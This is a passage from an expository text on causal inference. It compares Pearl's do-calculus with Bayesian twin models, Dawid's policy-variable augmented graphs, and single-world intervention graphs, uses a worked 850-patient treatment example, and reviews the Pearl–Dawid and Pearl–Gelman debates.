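Each shared parameter expresses an invariance assumption. Sharing γ, for example, has the same effect as keeping the factor P(z) in the truncated factorisation. The second copy omits φ because the doctors' prescribing habits do not influence a treatment that someone else sets.

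Lattimore and Rohde knew of no earlier work that stated this procedure directly, but *Causal Discovery from a Mixture of Experimental and Observational Data* (2013) uses much the same rule. For each record in which an experimenter set a variable, the rule removes the arrows into that variable, drops the matching parameters and keeps the rest.

### The predictive formula

Let θ stand for all the parameters, D for the past records and v* for the new patient's Z* and Y*. If we knew θ, the past records would tell us nothing more about the new patient, so the joint distribution has three factors:

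P(θ, D, v* | t*) = P(θ) P(D | θ) P(v* | θ, t*)

These are the prior distribution of the parameters, the probability of the records given the parameters, and the prediction for the new patient. The treatment t* is a constant with no distribution of its own, so choosing it tells us nothing about θ. Bayes' rule combines the first two factors into the posterior distribution P(θ | D), which describes what we believe about the parameters after seeing the records. Averaging over it gives

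P(y* | D, t*) = ∫ P(y* | θ, t*) P(θ | D) dθ.

In other words, we work out the recovery rate under the intervention for every possible setting of the parameters, then average those rates, giving more weight to settings that the records make more plausible. In the common-cause case, the rate inside the integral is

P(Y* = 1 | θ, t*) = ψ_t*,0 × (1 − γ) + ψ_t*,1 × γ,

which is the familiar weighted average of two group rates.

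### The 850 patients again

Lattimore and Rohde give each parameter a uniform prior, so that all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely before we see any data. If s patients out of n then recover, the posterior average of the recovery rate is (s + 1)/(n + 2), as if we had seen one extra recovery and one extra failure. The parameters remain independent of one another in the posterior, so we can put these averages straight into the formula. For T = 1 in the common-cause case, this gives

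(181/362) × (561/852) + (37/42) × (291/852) = 0.630.

| Case | Treatment | Do-calculus formula with observed frequencies | Twin model with uniform priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | T = 0 | 0.438 | 0.439 |
| Common cause | T = 1 | 0.636 | 0.630 |
| Intermediate variable | T = 0 | 0.556 | 0.555 |
| Intermediate variable | T = 1 | 0.540 | 0.539 |

The twin model recommends the same treatment as the do-calculus in each case. The largest gap, 0.006, comes almost entirely from the 40 mild cases on T = 1, whose estimated recovery rate falls from 36/40 = 0.900 to 37/42 = 0.881. With ten times as many patients in the same proportions, the gap would shrink to about 0.0007, because the two imaginary patients would count for less.

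This gap comes from how the probabilities are estimated, not from causation. The do-calculus gives a formula but doesn't specify how to estimate the probabilities in it, so adding one to the counts before applying the formula would also give 0.630.

In the intermediate-variable case, the posterior probability that T = 0 is the better treatment is only about 68 per cent (using a normal approximation). In the common-cause case, T = 1 is practically certain to be better.

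### The assumption is in the sharing

The twin models for the two cases use the recovery rates ψ in the same way and differ only in which distribution of Z the two copies share. In the common-cause case, the copies share P(z), which is given by a single number, γ. In the intermediate-variable case, they share P(z | t), which is given by two numbers, γ₀ and γ₁, one for each treatment. If we set T* = 1, the new patient therefore has Z* = 1 with probability 0.342 in the common-cause model and 0.102 in the intermediate-variable model, and this difference reverses the recommendation.

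The direction of the arrows in the copy for past patients doesn't matter. In the severity model, we could use Bayes' rule to redraw Z → T as T → Z, calculating P(t) and P(z | t) from γ and φ. The records would have the same probability, and the prediction for Z* would still use γ. With a do-operator acting on a single graph, reversing that arrow would change the answer. Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that Markov equivalence is no problem when we model both settings, because we then have to state how the two settings are related.

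CausalBayesConstruct takes the causal graph as an input and reproduces any mistakes in it, so it doesn't help us find the right relation. We also can't use Bayes' rule to choose between the two models from the 850 records. The records are 1.11 times as probable under the common-cause model as under the other, but only because of the priors. Uniform priors on P(z) and P(t | z) favour slightly different tables from uniform priors on P(t) and P(z | t). The difference disappears if we use a single prior over all eight cells of the table, like the one in *Bayesian estimation of causal effects from observational categorical data* (2025).

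Records of patients whose treatment was assigned would be informative, and they fit easily into the twin model. Suppose a hospital assigns T = 1 to 100 new patients. If Z is severity, about 34 of them should be mild cases, and their outcomes would nearly double the evidence about how mild cases do on T = 1. These records would update γ and ψ but not φ. Mlodozeniec and colleagues see the ease of combining observational and experimental data as one of the main attractions of a joint model.

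### The aspirin example

Mlodozeniec and colleagues use a twin model for their aspirin example, with headache severity Z, dose T and duration Y. All three variables are log-normal, which means that their logarithms follow a normal distribution. In logarithms, the two equations become

log T = a log Z + noise

log Y = b log Z − c log T + noise.

From these we can calculate how strong the association between dose and duration would be if aspirin did nothing (c = 0). For each extra unit of log dose, expected log severity is higher by aσ_Z²/(a²σ_Z² + σ_T²), where σ_Z² is the variance of log severity and σ_T² is the variance of the noise in the dose. With the researchers' illustrative values (a = 1.5, b = 2.68, σ_Z = 0.15 and σ_T = 0.07), this is 0.61. Multiplying by b gives 1.63 extra units of log duration, so people who took twice as much of a useless drug would have headaches about three times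 as long. When c = 1, the drug's benefit reduces the 1.63 to 0.63, the exponent among people who chose their own dose.

The twin model has one copy for the N people in a survey and another for someone who receives an assigned dose t*. Its joint density is

p(z*) q(t*) p(y* | z*, t*) × [product over the N people of p(zᵢ) p(tᵢ | zᵢ) p(yᵢ | zᵢ, tᵢ)] × p(θ),

where q puts all its probability on the assigned dose. The copies share every parameter except a and σ_T, which describe how people choose their own dose. For known parameters, the expected duration is

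E[Y* | θ] = (t*)^(−c) × exp(bμ_Z + (b²σ_Z² + σ_Y²)/2),

where μ_Z is the average log severity and σ_Y² the variance of the noise in log duration. The dose appears only in the first factor, so c alone determines the effect of changing it. To get an answer from the survey, we average this expression over the posterior distribution of the parameters.

We use the researchers' other values (μ_Z = 3.95 and σ_Y = 0.05) and assume doses are in milligrams and durations in minutes. People who chose 300 mg then had headaches lasting about 93 minutes on average, but if everyone had to take 300 mg, the average would be about 143 minutes. The first average is lower because people who chose 300 mg mostly had mild headaches.

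This works because the survey recorded severity. If it hadn't, the answer could depend on the prior however many people took part.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues warn against using the same pattern of sharing for every variable. Suppose the survey also measured people's prostaglandins after they took the tablets. Prostaglandins are substances through which aspirin acts on pain. A modeller who gave them the same distribution at every assigned dose would leave out of the model the main route by which aspirin works, because this treats an effect of the drug as if it were fixed before treatment, like severity on arrival.

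### A new patient or the same one

The second copy in CausalBayesConstruct describes a new patient. The twin network, which Pearl and Alexander Balke introduced in 1994, looks similar, but both of its copies describe the same person. The copies share that person's unobserved factors, such as constitution or mood, as well as the parameters that describe people in general.

In *Counterfactual Probabilities*, Balke and Pearl (2013) explain why this matters with a story about a party. Bob goes to 90 per cent of the parties that Ann attends and skips 90 per cent of those she misses. Tonight neither is there. Would Bob have come if Ann had? If he misses parties with Ann only when he is ill or busy, the probability is about 90 per cent. But if he misses them only when he is angry with her, and then does the opposite of whatever she does, the probability is 100 per cent. An angry Bob would have come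 tonight because Ann was absent, so he cannot be angry and would have come if she had.

A twin model that shares only parameters gives 90 per cent under either explanation, because it predicts what will happen at the next party someone brings Ann to, which is a different question.

The same distinction applies to the 850 patients. If Z is severity and there are no other common causes, a new severely ill patient has a 0.50 chance of recovery on T = 1, and a doctor choosing that patient's treatment needs only this figure. Among severe cases, 75 per cent do not recover on T = 0, and the share who would recover only on T = 1 could be anywhere from 25 to 50 per cent, depending on how far the two drugs help the same people. So if a severely ill patient received T = 0 and did not recover, the chance that they would have recovered on T = 1 could be anywhere from one third to two thirds.

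To answer a question about the same individual, the modeller has to decide which unobserved factors the copies share. Mlodozeniec and colleagues imagine a friend who took aspirin for a headache before an exam and wonders whether a larger dose would have ended it sooner. Suppose she took 300 mg and the headache lasted 120 minutes. With the values above, sharing both her severity and the noise in the duration implies that 600 mg would have cut it to exactly 60 minutes. Sharing the noise makes sense if it represents her weight or general health, but there is little reason to share it if it represents chance variation in how much aspirin a tablet contains. Sharing only severity gives an average of about 58 minutes, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 50 to 66. The usual definition of a counterfactual requires sharing all the noise, which Mlodozeniec and colleagues consider too restrictive.

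### How far the agreement goes and what it costs

If the data cover every variable and every combination of values has positive probability, the twin model must agree with the do-calculus in large samples. Each factor for the new patient uses the same parameters as the matching factor for past patients. As records accumulate, the posterior for these parameters concentrates on their true values, and the prediction approaches the truncated factorisation. For hidden variables, Lattimore and Rohde give two worked examples instead of a general proof.

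They also acknowledge that the twin model is "more cumbersome and computationally expensive" and describe its advantage as mostly conceptual. In the three-variable example, the graph grows from three nodes to nine.

The do-calculus can also show that some variables are unnecessary. In the fever story, it gives P(y | t), so we need only two recovery rates, 250/450 and 216/400. The twin model gives nearly the same figures but uses six parameters. If Z were a detailed temperature chart with 100 possible values, the twin model would need 200 recovery rates, each estimated from about four patients on average. Uniform priors would then pull many of the estimates noticeably towards one half.

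Bayesians can avoid some of this work by using the do-calculus or the back-door criterion first. *Bayesian estimation of causal effects from observational categorical data* puts priors directly on the distributions in the back-door formula, without fitting the full causal model.

Software can make the copy automatically. Basis' *Causal probabilistic programming without tears*, a tutorial for a library called ChiRho, uses an invented model in which stress makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. Cancer occurs in 71 per cent of smokers and 24 per cent of non-smokers. The tutorial first rewrites the program by hand so that stress no longer affects smoking. Cancer then occurs in 50 per cent of people if everyone smokes and 45 per cent if nobody does. The tutorial next uses a function named do to produce the same modified program. The function of that name in PyMC (2024), a Python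 library for Bayesian modelling, returns a separate model with the treatment replaced and the remaining variables cloned. Both functions leave all other mechanisms unchanged, so a user who expects the intervention to change another mechanism has to model that change separately.

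## Intervention as an explicit policy variable in the graph

Each shared parameter in a twin model expresses an invariance assumption. We can express the same assumption in a single graph by adding a variable for whether anyone has intervened. For a binary treatment T, this policy variable, F_T, has three values. F_T = 0 means that someone sets T to 0, F_T = 1 means that someone sets T to 1, and F_T = idle means that nobody intervenes. Adding F_T and an arrow F_T → T to the original graph gives an augmented graph.

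The new arrow changes how T gets its value, as Peña, in *Causal Inference with Graphical Models*, a set of lecture slides, sets out. If F_T is idle, T depends on its other parents as before. If F_T = 1, then T = 1 with certainty. In the severity story, a severe case gets T = 1 with probability 0.64 when doctors choose, 1 when F_T = 1 and 0 when F_T = 0. The full model is

P(z, t, y | F_T) = P(z) P(t | z, F_T) P(y | t, z).

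With F_T = idle, the product is the observational distribution. With F_T = 1, its middle factor is 1 for T = 1 and 0 for T = 0, which leaves the truncated factorisation. The same graph covers both observation and intervention, so we don't have to delete any arrows.

In Dawid's words, T describes "what value was taken", and F_T describes how T came to take it. Two patients can both have T = 1, one because a doctor chose it and the other because the hospital gives it to everybody. If Z is severity, the first patient has a 90 per cent chance of being a severe case and the second has a 66 per cent chance.

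Dawid credits Pearl with pioneering such variables in 1993, and is puzzled that Pearl largely stopped using them soon afterwards. Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines called them policy variables in a book also published in 1993, as Richardson and Robins (2023) note in *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality*. Dawid, who calls them regime indicators, introduced augmented graphs in 2002 and has built his approach to causality on these graphs.

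### The two cases as independence statements

Write A ⊥ B | C for "A is independent of B given C". The common-cause case then consists of two statements:

Z ⊥ F_T

Y ⊥ F_T | (Z, T)

If Z is severity, the first line means that 34 per cent of patients are mild cases whether or not anyone intervenes. The second line means that patients of the same severity on the same drug recover at the same rate, regardless of how they came to take it.

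The intermediate-variable case needs only one statement:

(Y, Z) ⊥ F_T | T

Among the 400 patients on T = 1, for example, 45 per cent had a persistent fever and recovered. The statement implies that this share and those for the other three combinations of fever and recovery would be the same if everyone had to take T = 1.

We can split this statement into Z ⊥ F_T | T and Y ⊥ F_T | (Z, T). The same condition on Y therefore holds in both cases, which differ only in whether Z is independent of F_T unconditionally or conditional on T. The two cases can't both be true for this table, because they imply different shares of Z = 1 when everyone gets T = 1.

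The treatment formulas follow from these statements. In the common-cause case,

P(y | F_T = t) = Σ_z P(y | z, F_T = t) P(z | F_T = t) (ordinary probability)

= Σ_z P(y | z, T = t, F_T = t) P(z | F_T = t) (F_T = t forces T = t)

= Σ_z P(y | z, T = t, F_T = idle) P(z | F_T = idle) (the two independences)

and in the intermediate-variable case,

P(y | F_T = t) = P(y | T = t, F_T = t) = P(y | T = t, F_T = idle).

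Everything in the final expressions has F_T = idle, so we can calculate it from the records of the 850 patients.

Moralisation works the same way on augmented graphs as on ordinary ones. In the severity graph, F_T and Z are both parents of T, so when we test Y ⊥ F_T | (Z, T) we draw a line between them. Every path from F_T to Y still passes through Z or T, so the independence holds. The same test gives the following results for the other statements and for the story in which Z is a rash.

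| Does the graph imply it? | Z is severity | Z is fever | Z is a rash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z ⊥ F_T | Yes | No | Yes |
| Z ⊥ F_T given T | No | Yes | No |
| Y ⊥ F_T given T | No | Yes | Yes |
| Y ⊥ F_T given Z and T | Yes | Yes | No |

The severity and fever graphs are Markov equivalent without F_T but not with it, because only the severity graph then contains an immorality, F_T → T ← Z. Dawid makes the same comparison with a chain and a fork.

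Some arrows still have no causal meaning. In the fever graph we could reverse Z → Y and get an equivalent augmented graph, since (Y, Z) ⊥ F_T | T is symmetric in fever and recovery. A hospital that can only choose the drug doesn't need to know which of them affects the other. The severity statements can also hold when the causal story behind them is false. If doctors prescribed by age, and age were associated with severity but affected recovery in no other way, severity would have no influence on prescribing, but both statements would still hold and the formula would be correct.

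If every variable has its own policy variable, the augmented graph is not equivalent to any other of its kind, and every arrow has causal meaning. Dawid points out that this fully augmented graph has the same content as Pearl's causal graph, which looks like an ordinary probabilistic one. He prefers to draw the policy variables explicitly, so that nobody mistakes one interpretation for the other. But drawing them doesn't justify the graph's causal assumptions, and he warns against adding one to every variable without thinking.

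### Rules 2 and 3 in the augmented graph

Peña restates two rules of the do-calculus as tests of whether the graph separates Y from a policy variable. For an intervention on T alone, they become:

Rule 2: P(y | do(t), z) = P(y | t, z) if Y ⊥ F_T | (Z, T)

Rule 3: P(y | do(t), z) = P(y | z) if Y ⊥ F_T | Z

In Rule 2 we know the value of T, and the independence means that how T got that value makes no difference. In Rule 3 we don't condition on T, so the independence means that the whole intervention is irrelevant to Y once we know Z. The two statements for the common-cause case are the conditions for using Rule 3 on Z and Rule 2 on Y.

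This version also removes the need for a separate condition about descendants in Rule 3. In the earlier example, doctors tend to give a blood-pressure drug to frail patients. If we condition on blood pressure, the drug stays in the graph because it is an ancestor of blood pressure. Moralisation then joins F_T to frailty, since both are parents of the drug. This opens a path from F_T through frailty to strokes, so the test correctly fails.

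The advantage is clearer with two treatments. Dawid considers a patient who receives a first drug X₀, has an early response Z and then receives a second drug X₁. A characteristic H, missing from the records, affects both the early response and the choice of the second drug, but affects the final outcome Y only through them. With Pearl's rules, Dawid uses Rule 2 twice and Rule 3 once, each time on a graph with different arrows removed. With policy variables F₀ and F₁, he reads two independences from one graph:

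Y ⊥ (F₀, X₀, F₁) | (Z, X₁)

Z ⊥ (F₀, F₁) | X₀

These give the effect of setting both drugs:

P(y | F₀ = x₀, F₁ = x₁) = Σ_z P(y | x₁, z) P(z | x₀)

If 60 per cent of patients respond early to the first drug, and the second drug cures 90 per cent of early responders and 50 per cent of the rest, the overall recovery rate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74.

### Independence from a variable with no probability distribution

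Independence usually relates two random quantities, but F_T represents a choice and has no probability distribution. The statement Y ⊥ F_T | T means that the distribution of Y given T = t is the same whether F_T is idle or equal to t, which doesn't require F_T to have a distribution.

This is an example of extended conditional independence, in which A ⊥ B | C means that the distribution of A given B = b and C = c depends only on c. B and C may include quantities that are not random, but A must be random.

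Constantinou and Dawid (2015), in *Extended Conditional Independence and Applications in Causal Inference*, point out that statisticians have long used this idea for unknown parameters. In a sample from a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and variance 1, changing θ shifts all the measurements by the same amount, so the distribution of the gap between the largest and smallest doesn't depend on θ. We can call the gap independent of θ without treating θ as random.

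We need a proof that the usual rules for combining independences still apply. Constantinou and Dawid prove that they do in some cases, including when all the random variables are discrete, as in the example of the 850 patients.

However, if X is independent of Y given Z, and independent of Z given Y, it doesn't follow that X is independent of Y and Z together. Suppose two clinics with different recovery rates each have two surgeons and two nurses, and a patient's surgeon and nurse must come from the same clinic. Within a clinic, recovery doesn't depend on who treats the patient. Once we know the nurse, also knowing the surgeon doesn't help us predict recovery, and vice versa. But recovery is not independent of the pair, because knowing who treated the patient identifies the clinic.

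Dawid warned about this kind of inference in 1979, but made it himself in 2020 when he extended his theory to several treatments. His proof treated the policy variables as independent random variables, which he thought was harmless. Richardson and Robins gave a counterexample with the same structure as the two clinics. They also showed that his conclusion still holds if we can always remove at least one intervention from a permitted combination and be left with another permitted combination. Dawid accepted the correction in *Potential outcomes and decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2024).

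Peña gives F_T an arbitrary prior distribution, which doesn't affect the answer as long as every value of F_T has positive probability and we always condition on F_T afterwards. If we don't condition, the prior matters. Suppose F_T is idle with probability 0.8 and takes each of the other values with probability 0.1. In the severity example, P(Y = 1 | T = 1) is then 0.560, a mixture of the 0.540 among patients whose doctors chose T = 1 and the 0.636 expected if every patient had to take T = 1. A different prior would give a different mixture, and the hospital can't use any of them to choose a drug.

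### The treatment a patient would have received

Independence statements make the invariance assumptions precise but give no reason to believe them. To supply one, Dawid introduces another variable, the intention to treat T*, which is the treatment a patient would receive if nobody interfered. If F_T is idle, then T = T*. Otherwise T = F_T, whatever T* is.

His argument uses three assumptions. The first is that T* ⊥ F_T, which is reasonable because T* is settled before anyone intervenes. Next comes distributional consistency, which means that patients who were going to receive t anyway do just as well if someone makes them take it. The remaining assumption is ignorability, Y ⊥ T* | (T, F_T). This means that once someone sets the treatment, knowing what the patient would otherwise have received tells us nothing more about the outcome. If nobody interferes, the statement is trivially true,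 because T* is then the same as T. Consistency and ignorability together give

P(y | T = t, F_T = idle) = P(y | T* = t, F_T = t) = P(y | F_T = t),

which is the statement Y ⊥ F_T | T.

If doctors give T = 1 mostly to severe cases, ignorability is false, because T* = 1 is a sign of severe illness. It may still hold among patients of equal severity. This conditional version, Y ⊥ T* | (Z, T, F_T), together with the assumption that intervening changes neither Z nor T*, leads to the two statements for the common-cause case. In the fever story, ignorability has to hold for fever and recovery together. This is plausible because T* was determined by pharmacy stock, which had nothing to do with the patients' health.

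We can use T* to see where the two cases differ. The table shows how many of the 850 patients would recover if they all received the same treatment.

| Everyone receives | Recoveries among those who would have received it anyway | Recoveries among the others, if Z is severity | Recoveries among the others, if Z is fever |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0 | 250 of 450 | 122 of 400 | 222 of 400 |
| T = 1 | 216 of 400 | 325 of 450 | 243 of 450 |

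Given distributional consistency, the recoveries among patients who would have received the treatment anyway can be read directly from the records. The predicted recoveries among the other patients depend on ignorability. If Z is severity, 325 of the 541 recoveries predicted for T = 1 are among patients who actually received T = 0.

The table also gives the effect of treatment on the treated, which is the effect of T = 1 on recovery among the 400 patients whose doctors chose it. If Z is severity, 216 of them recover on T = 1 and 122 would have recovered on T = 0, so T = 1 raises their recovery rate by 23.5 percentage points. If Z is fever, T = 1 lowers it by about 1.6 points.

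No analysis of the existing records can test ignorability, because everyone with T* = 0 received T = 0. Dawid regards randomisation as the most convincing reason to assume it. A hospital could test conditional ignorability with new data by asking doctors to write down which drug they would choose and then assigning the drug by some other rule. If patients of equal severity on the same drug recovered at different rates depending on what their doctor had written, the assumption would be false.

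Even with ignorability, the records must be relevant to the patients we want to treat. Dawid describes a trial restricted to men aged 25 to 49 with mild headaches, whose results may be of little use for treating a 20-year-old woman with a severe headache. He also assumes that one person's outcome doesn't depend on other people's treatment. That assumption would be wrong for a vaccine that protects people by reducing the spread of a disease.

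### Single-world intervention graphs

Thomas Richardson and James Robins, who had developed their own graphs for interventions, welcomed the addition of T* because it brought Dawid's theory close to theirs. They work with potential outcomes such as Y(t), the outcome a patient would have if someone set the treatment to t.

To draw a single-world intervention graph, we split the treatment into two nodes. One is the treatment the patient would have received, and it keeps the arrows into T. The other is the fixed value t, which keeps the arrows out of T. We then relabel the outcome as Y(t). In the severity story this gives Z → T, Z → Y(t) and t → Y(t). The only connection between T and Y(t) is through Z, so Y(t) ⊥ T | Z. The familiar formula follows:

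P(Y(t) = y) = Σ_z P(Y(t) = y | z) P(z)

= Σ_z P(Y(t) = y | T = t, z) P(z) (independence)

= Σ_z P(y | t, z) P(z) (consistency)

The graph is "single-world" because it describes one setting of the treatment at a time. It needs no assumption about how Y(0) and Y(1) are related in the same patient.

Richardson and Robins show that Dawid's theory has the same structure. Their T corresponds to his T*, their fixed value t to F_T = t, and the distribution of Y(t) to the distribution of Y when F_T = t. Their condition Y(t) ⊥ T | Z is therefore his conditional ignorability.

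They recommend keeping T* in the final graph and dropping T, whereas Dawid does the opposite. Since T* and F_T determine T exactly, including all three in the graph creates independences that the usual graph test can miss. Their reformulation also needs fewer conditions than Dawid's. For three variables and one treatment, it needs three conditions plus distributional consistency, while his needs five.

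Richardson and Robins illustrate their main reason for keeping T* with an example about a dietary supplement. People who take it have lower cholesterol than people who don't, but only because of other differences between them. The manufacturer pays a company to confirm the result in a randomised trial, and the company alters the measuring software so that the trial matches the earlier study. The condition Y ⊥ F_T | T then holds, because cholesterol readings among people on the supplement are the same in the study and the trial. They argue that Dawid's graph without T* cannot distinguish this rigged match from a real effect. With T*, we could see that trial participants who would have taken the supplement anyway have lower readings than others assigned to take it, so ignorability fails.

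Dawid replies that the meaning of F_T depends on which intervention it represents. Here it represents taking the supplement and having one's cholesterol measured with the altered software. Few people would consider doing both, but for those who do, the observational study predicts the result correctly, and Dawid is willing to call the relationship causal. This is a fair defence of the notation, but customers who want to lower their actual cholesterol are considering a different intervention. For that intervention, Y ⊥ F_T | T is false, and customers could not discover this from the published results of the study and the trial.

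Dawid also argues that ignorability can sometimes be justified without an argument about T*. For example, a medical test may detect a disease equally well in every hospital. If T is whether the patient has the disease, Y is the test result and F_T is the hospital, then Y ⊥ F_T | T expresses this, even though the disease is not a treatment anyone intended to give.

The two sides also disagree about potential outcomes. Richardson and Robins argue that if T* is settled before anyone intervenes, it should be the same variable with and without the intervention, not just have the same distribution. They see no benefit in assuming consistency only for distributions when it is natural to assume it for each patient. Dawid answers that such assumptions about individuals may be intuitive but add nothing to the analysis. He compares giving each patient a separate Y(t) for every treatment to giving a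 measurement a separate version for every possible value of an unknown parameter. Only the distribution of each version matters, he argues, and no data can show how the versions are related. Even so, he calls the differences between the two approaches "few and largely inconsequential".

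## Is the do-operator needed? The arguments and replies

For the 850 patients, twin models and augmented graphs recommend the same treatments as the do-operator. Pearl has nevertheless long argued that ordinary probability is not enough for causal questions. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. The observational distribution does not determine what would happen if someone acted.
2. Probability theory describes only observational distributions.
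3. So we cannot state causal claims in the language of probability, and we need new vocabulary such as do().

Lattimore and Rohde quote Pearl's 2001 claim that the probability calculus cannot express the fact that mud does not cause rain. Each is more likely on days when the other occurs, so their joint distribution doesn't show which causes the other.

Critics accept this point about observational distributions, which the 850 records illustrate and the causal hierarchy theorem generalises, but they argue that probability theory can also describe interventions. For example, a probability model can include days on which somebody makes mud with a garden hose. Suppose it rains on 30 per cent of days when nobody uses the hose, and would still rain on 30 per cent of days if somebody used it every morning. Rain is then independent of a policy variable for hosing, and the equality of the two probabilities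 expresses the fact that mud does not cause rain.

The argument seems valid because the word "distribution" changes meaning partway through. If it means the distribution of the variables when nobody interferes, probability theory can describe other things too. If it means any probability distribution, then another distribution can express what the observational one leaves out.

Pearl could answer that a policy variable is itself new vocabulary, and in *Causation and decision* (2022) he calls it the only "extra-statistical object" in Dawid's framework. The meaning of F_T = 1, that someone sets the treatment, comes from outside probability theory. But so does the meaning of every other variable, since we can't learn from the rules of probability that Y = 1 stands for recovery. In the lecture slides *Causal Inference Isn't What You Think It Is*, Dawid (2020) lists the belief that causal inference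 needs more than standard statistical tools as one of several "woolly misconceptions".

### A narrow sense of "statistical"

Mlodozeniec and colleagues think the debate rests on a confusion about the word "statistical". Pearl uses it for the study of a distribution under fixed conditions. By this definition, a statistician who knew the observational distribution exactly would have nothing left to do, and every question about changed conditions would be causal. But statisticians have long studied changed conditions, such as how well a model fitted to winter patients will work in summer. In off-policy reinforcement learning, researchers use records made under one decision rule to estimate how well another rule would do, a problem very close to the hospital's.

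The three researchers collected more than a dozen statements from the literature that seem to contradict their view. One is that nobody can answer the question "Will my headache be gone if I take that pill?" with statistical tools alone. They reply that such statements are true of someone who models only the observed setting, but that nothing in statistics requires people to model only that setting.

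Pearl's 2009 overview of the field instead divides concepts into causal and "associational" ones, where an associational concept is definable from the joint distribution of the observed variables. Mlodozeniec and colleagues find this distinction clearer. It also makes the necessity claim much weaker, because the claim is then only that the observational distribution does not contain causal assumptions, which nobody in the dispute denies.

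They also quote a joke by the machine-learning researcher Taco Cohen, that a causal Bayesian network is "a Bayesian Network with the word 'causal' prepended". A Bayesian network is a probability distribution together with a DAG that lists its independences. They take the joke half seriously, because they think the label only means that we intend to use the graph to predict interventions. The definition by Bareinboim and colleagues has more content, since it ties the graph to a family of interventional distributions, but each of these is an ordinary probability distribution.

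One of the best-known slogans on Pearl's side, "we need to enrich our language with a do-operator", comes from Dennis Lindley, a leading Bayesian statistician. Mlodozeniec and colleagues attribute it to Pearl, who was quoting Lindley. Lattimore and Rohde, who argue that Bayesians don't need the operator, describe their conclusion as similar to that of a 1981 paper by Lindley and a co-author.

### One step or two

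Rohde (2022), in *Causal Inference, is just Inference*, argues that Bayesian decision theory needs only one step, conditioning on the data. He objects to the common view that causal inference is a separate step, with its own principles, that comes after statistical estimation. In the severity story, we write down the twin model, condition on the 850 records and obtain the new patient's chance of recovery on each drug, without first estimating an association and then converting it into an effect.

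Fernández-Loría (2025), in *Causal Inference Isn't Special*, reaches a similar view from predictive modelling. Causal inference and predictive modelling both start with labelled data from a source domain. In the hospital example, the source domain is patients whose doctors chose the drug, but the hospital needs predictions for patients who all receive the same drug.

Pearl divides the work differently, as he explained in the comments on a June 2019 blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, who had written that a causal model is a special case of a predictive model. Pearl starts with a causal quantity and a set of causal assumptions. He then looks for an estimand, a formula that contains only observational probabilities and equals the causal quantity if the assumptions are true. He can then forget the assumptions and estimate the formula from data. For the severity story, the estimand is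 Σ_z P(y | t, z) P(z).

An advantage of Pearl's order is that we find out whether the data could answer the question before we collect any. If no estimand exists, his procedure stops, whereas the Bayesian calculation still produces an answer, which may come partly from the prior. Rohde's single step also covers only the calculation. Somebody must first decide which parameters the two copies of the system share.

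### Gelman and Pearl in 2019

Gelman had already clashed with Pearl that January in a review of *The Book of Why*, a popular book by Pearl and the science writer Dana Mackenzie. In the review, *"The Book of Why" by Pearl and Mackenzie* (Gelman, 2019), he praised the book's examples but found it "baffling" that Pearl complicates statistical problems by putting them in a causal structure. He said existing methods such as hierarchical regression and poststratification already solve real problems in causal inference. Poststratification means estimating a result separately in each group, then weighting the groups to match a target population, as in the calculation for the severity story.

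Pearl (2019), in *More on Gelman's views of causal inference*, replied that these methods cannot solve any causal problem, because they cannot represent causal assumptions. Poststratification, for example, is valid only after we have decided what to stratify on. The 850 records support this, because we choose the wrong drug if Z is fever and we weight the fever groups by their shares of the whole population.

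Gelman answered that the two of them agreed and differed "just on terminology". He said that data analysis alone cannot solve a causal problem, and that by "the apparatus of statistics" he had also meant the assumptions that connect a probability model to causes.

Pearl welcomed this but still saw a difference. He split the work into stating the assumptions, finding which formula they justify, and estimating that formula. He complained that many statisticians and economists skip the second task and assume ignorability because it justifies an estimate they already know how to make. Gelman denied doing so and pointed out that his textbook has three chapters on causal inference.

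To settle the matter, Pearl proposed a toy problem in which education X affects salary Y only through skill Z. He asked readers to find the effect of education on salary without using graphs, and later reported that nobody had tried.

An extended probability model solves it quickly. We assume that the distribution of skill given education, and of salary given skill, would be the same if someone else decided who was educated. Then

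P(y | F_X = x) = Σ_z P(z | x) P(y | z).

Suppose 60 per cent of graduates and 30 per cent of other people have the skill, and that 70 per cent of skilled people and 20 per cent of unskilled people earn a high salary. If everyone graduated, 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 50 per cent would earn a high salary, compared with 35 per cent if nobody did. We could also write the assumptions as statements about potential outcomes. Pearl himself says that researchers who use potential outcomes fail to solve the problem out of habit, not because they can't. The challenge therefore tests how easily people find a solution in each notation, not whether one exists.

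Gelman's more practical complaint is that causal graphs are qualitative. His June 2019 post discusses guidance from a group of journal editors, who say that controlling for smoking removes the confounding in a study of exercise and lung cancer. Gelman replies that smoking affects lung cancer so strongly that small errors in measuring it could outweigh any effect of exercise. Suppose that 20 in 1,000 smokers and 1 in 1,000 non-smokers get the disease, and that exercise does nothing. If 5 per cent of exercisers recorded as non-smokers actually smoke, compared with 10 per cent of non-exercisers, exercise will appear to cut the risk by a third among recorded non-smokers. A careful graph would have separate nodes for actual and recorded smoking, but we would still need numbers to know whether the difference mattered. We would need them with an augmented graph too, so the complaint doesn't favour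 policy variables over the do-operator.

### Pearl and Dawid in 2022

At the start of his exchange with Dawid, Pearl concedes that a suitable policy variable gives Dawid's framework all the capabilities of the do-calculus for questions about interventions. His objections are about where the causal information comes from, how best to write it down, and which questions Dawid leaves out.

Pearl begins with a graph like the one for the severity story, with arrows Z → T, Z → Y and T → Y, and reverses every arrow. Both graphs fit the 850 records, but they imply different independences once we add F_T → T. In the original, Z is independent of F_T. In the reversed graph, Y is independent of F_T, so the choice of drug would make no difference to recovery. He concludes that the graph must contain causal information before we add a policy variable, and that Dawid's analysts therefore cannot avoid the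 language of causal arrows.

Dawid agrees about the danger and offers a simpler example. The graphs T → Y and T ← Y are equivalent, but F_T → T → Y means the distribution of Y given T is the same however T got its value, while F_T → T ← Y means intervening on T does not affect Y. However, he denies that he ever adds F_T to an observational graph. He starts with an augmented graph that already expresses his causal assumptions. He thinks Pearl does the same but leaves the policy variables out of the drawing.

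Both accept that causal knowledge has to come first, but that doesn't mean the knowledge must take the form of arrows. For example, a doctor who tells us that a hospital-wide order would not change how ill people are when they arrive has given us Z ⊥ F_T without saying what causes what.

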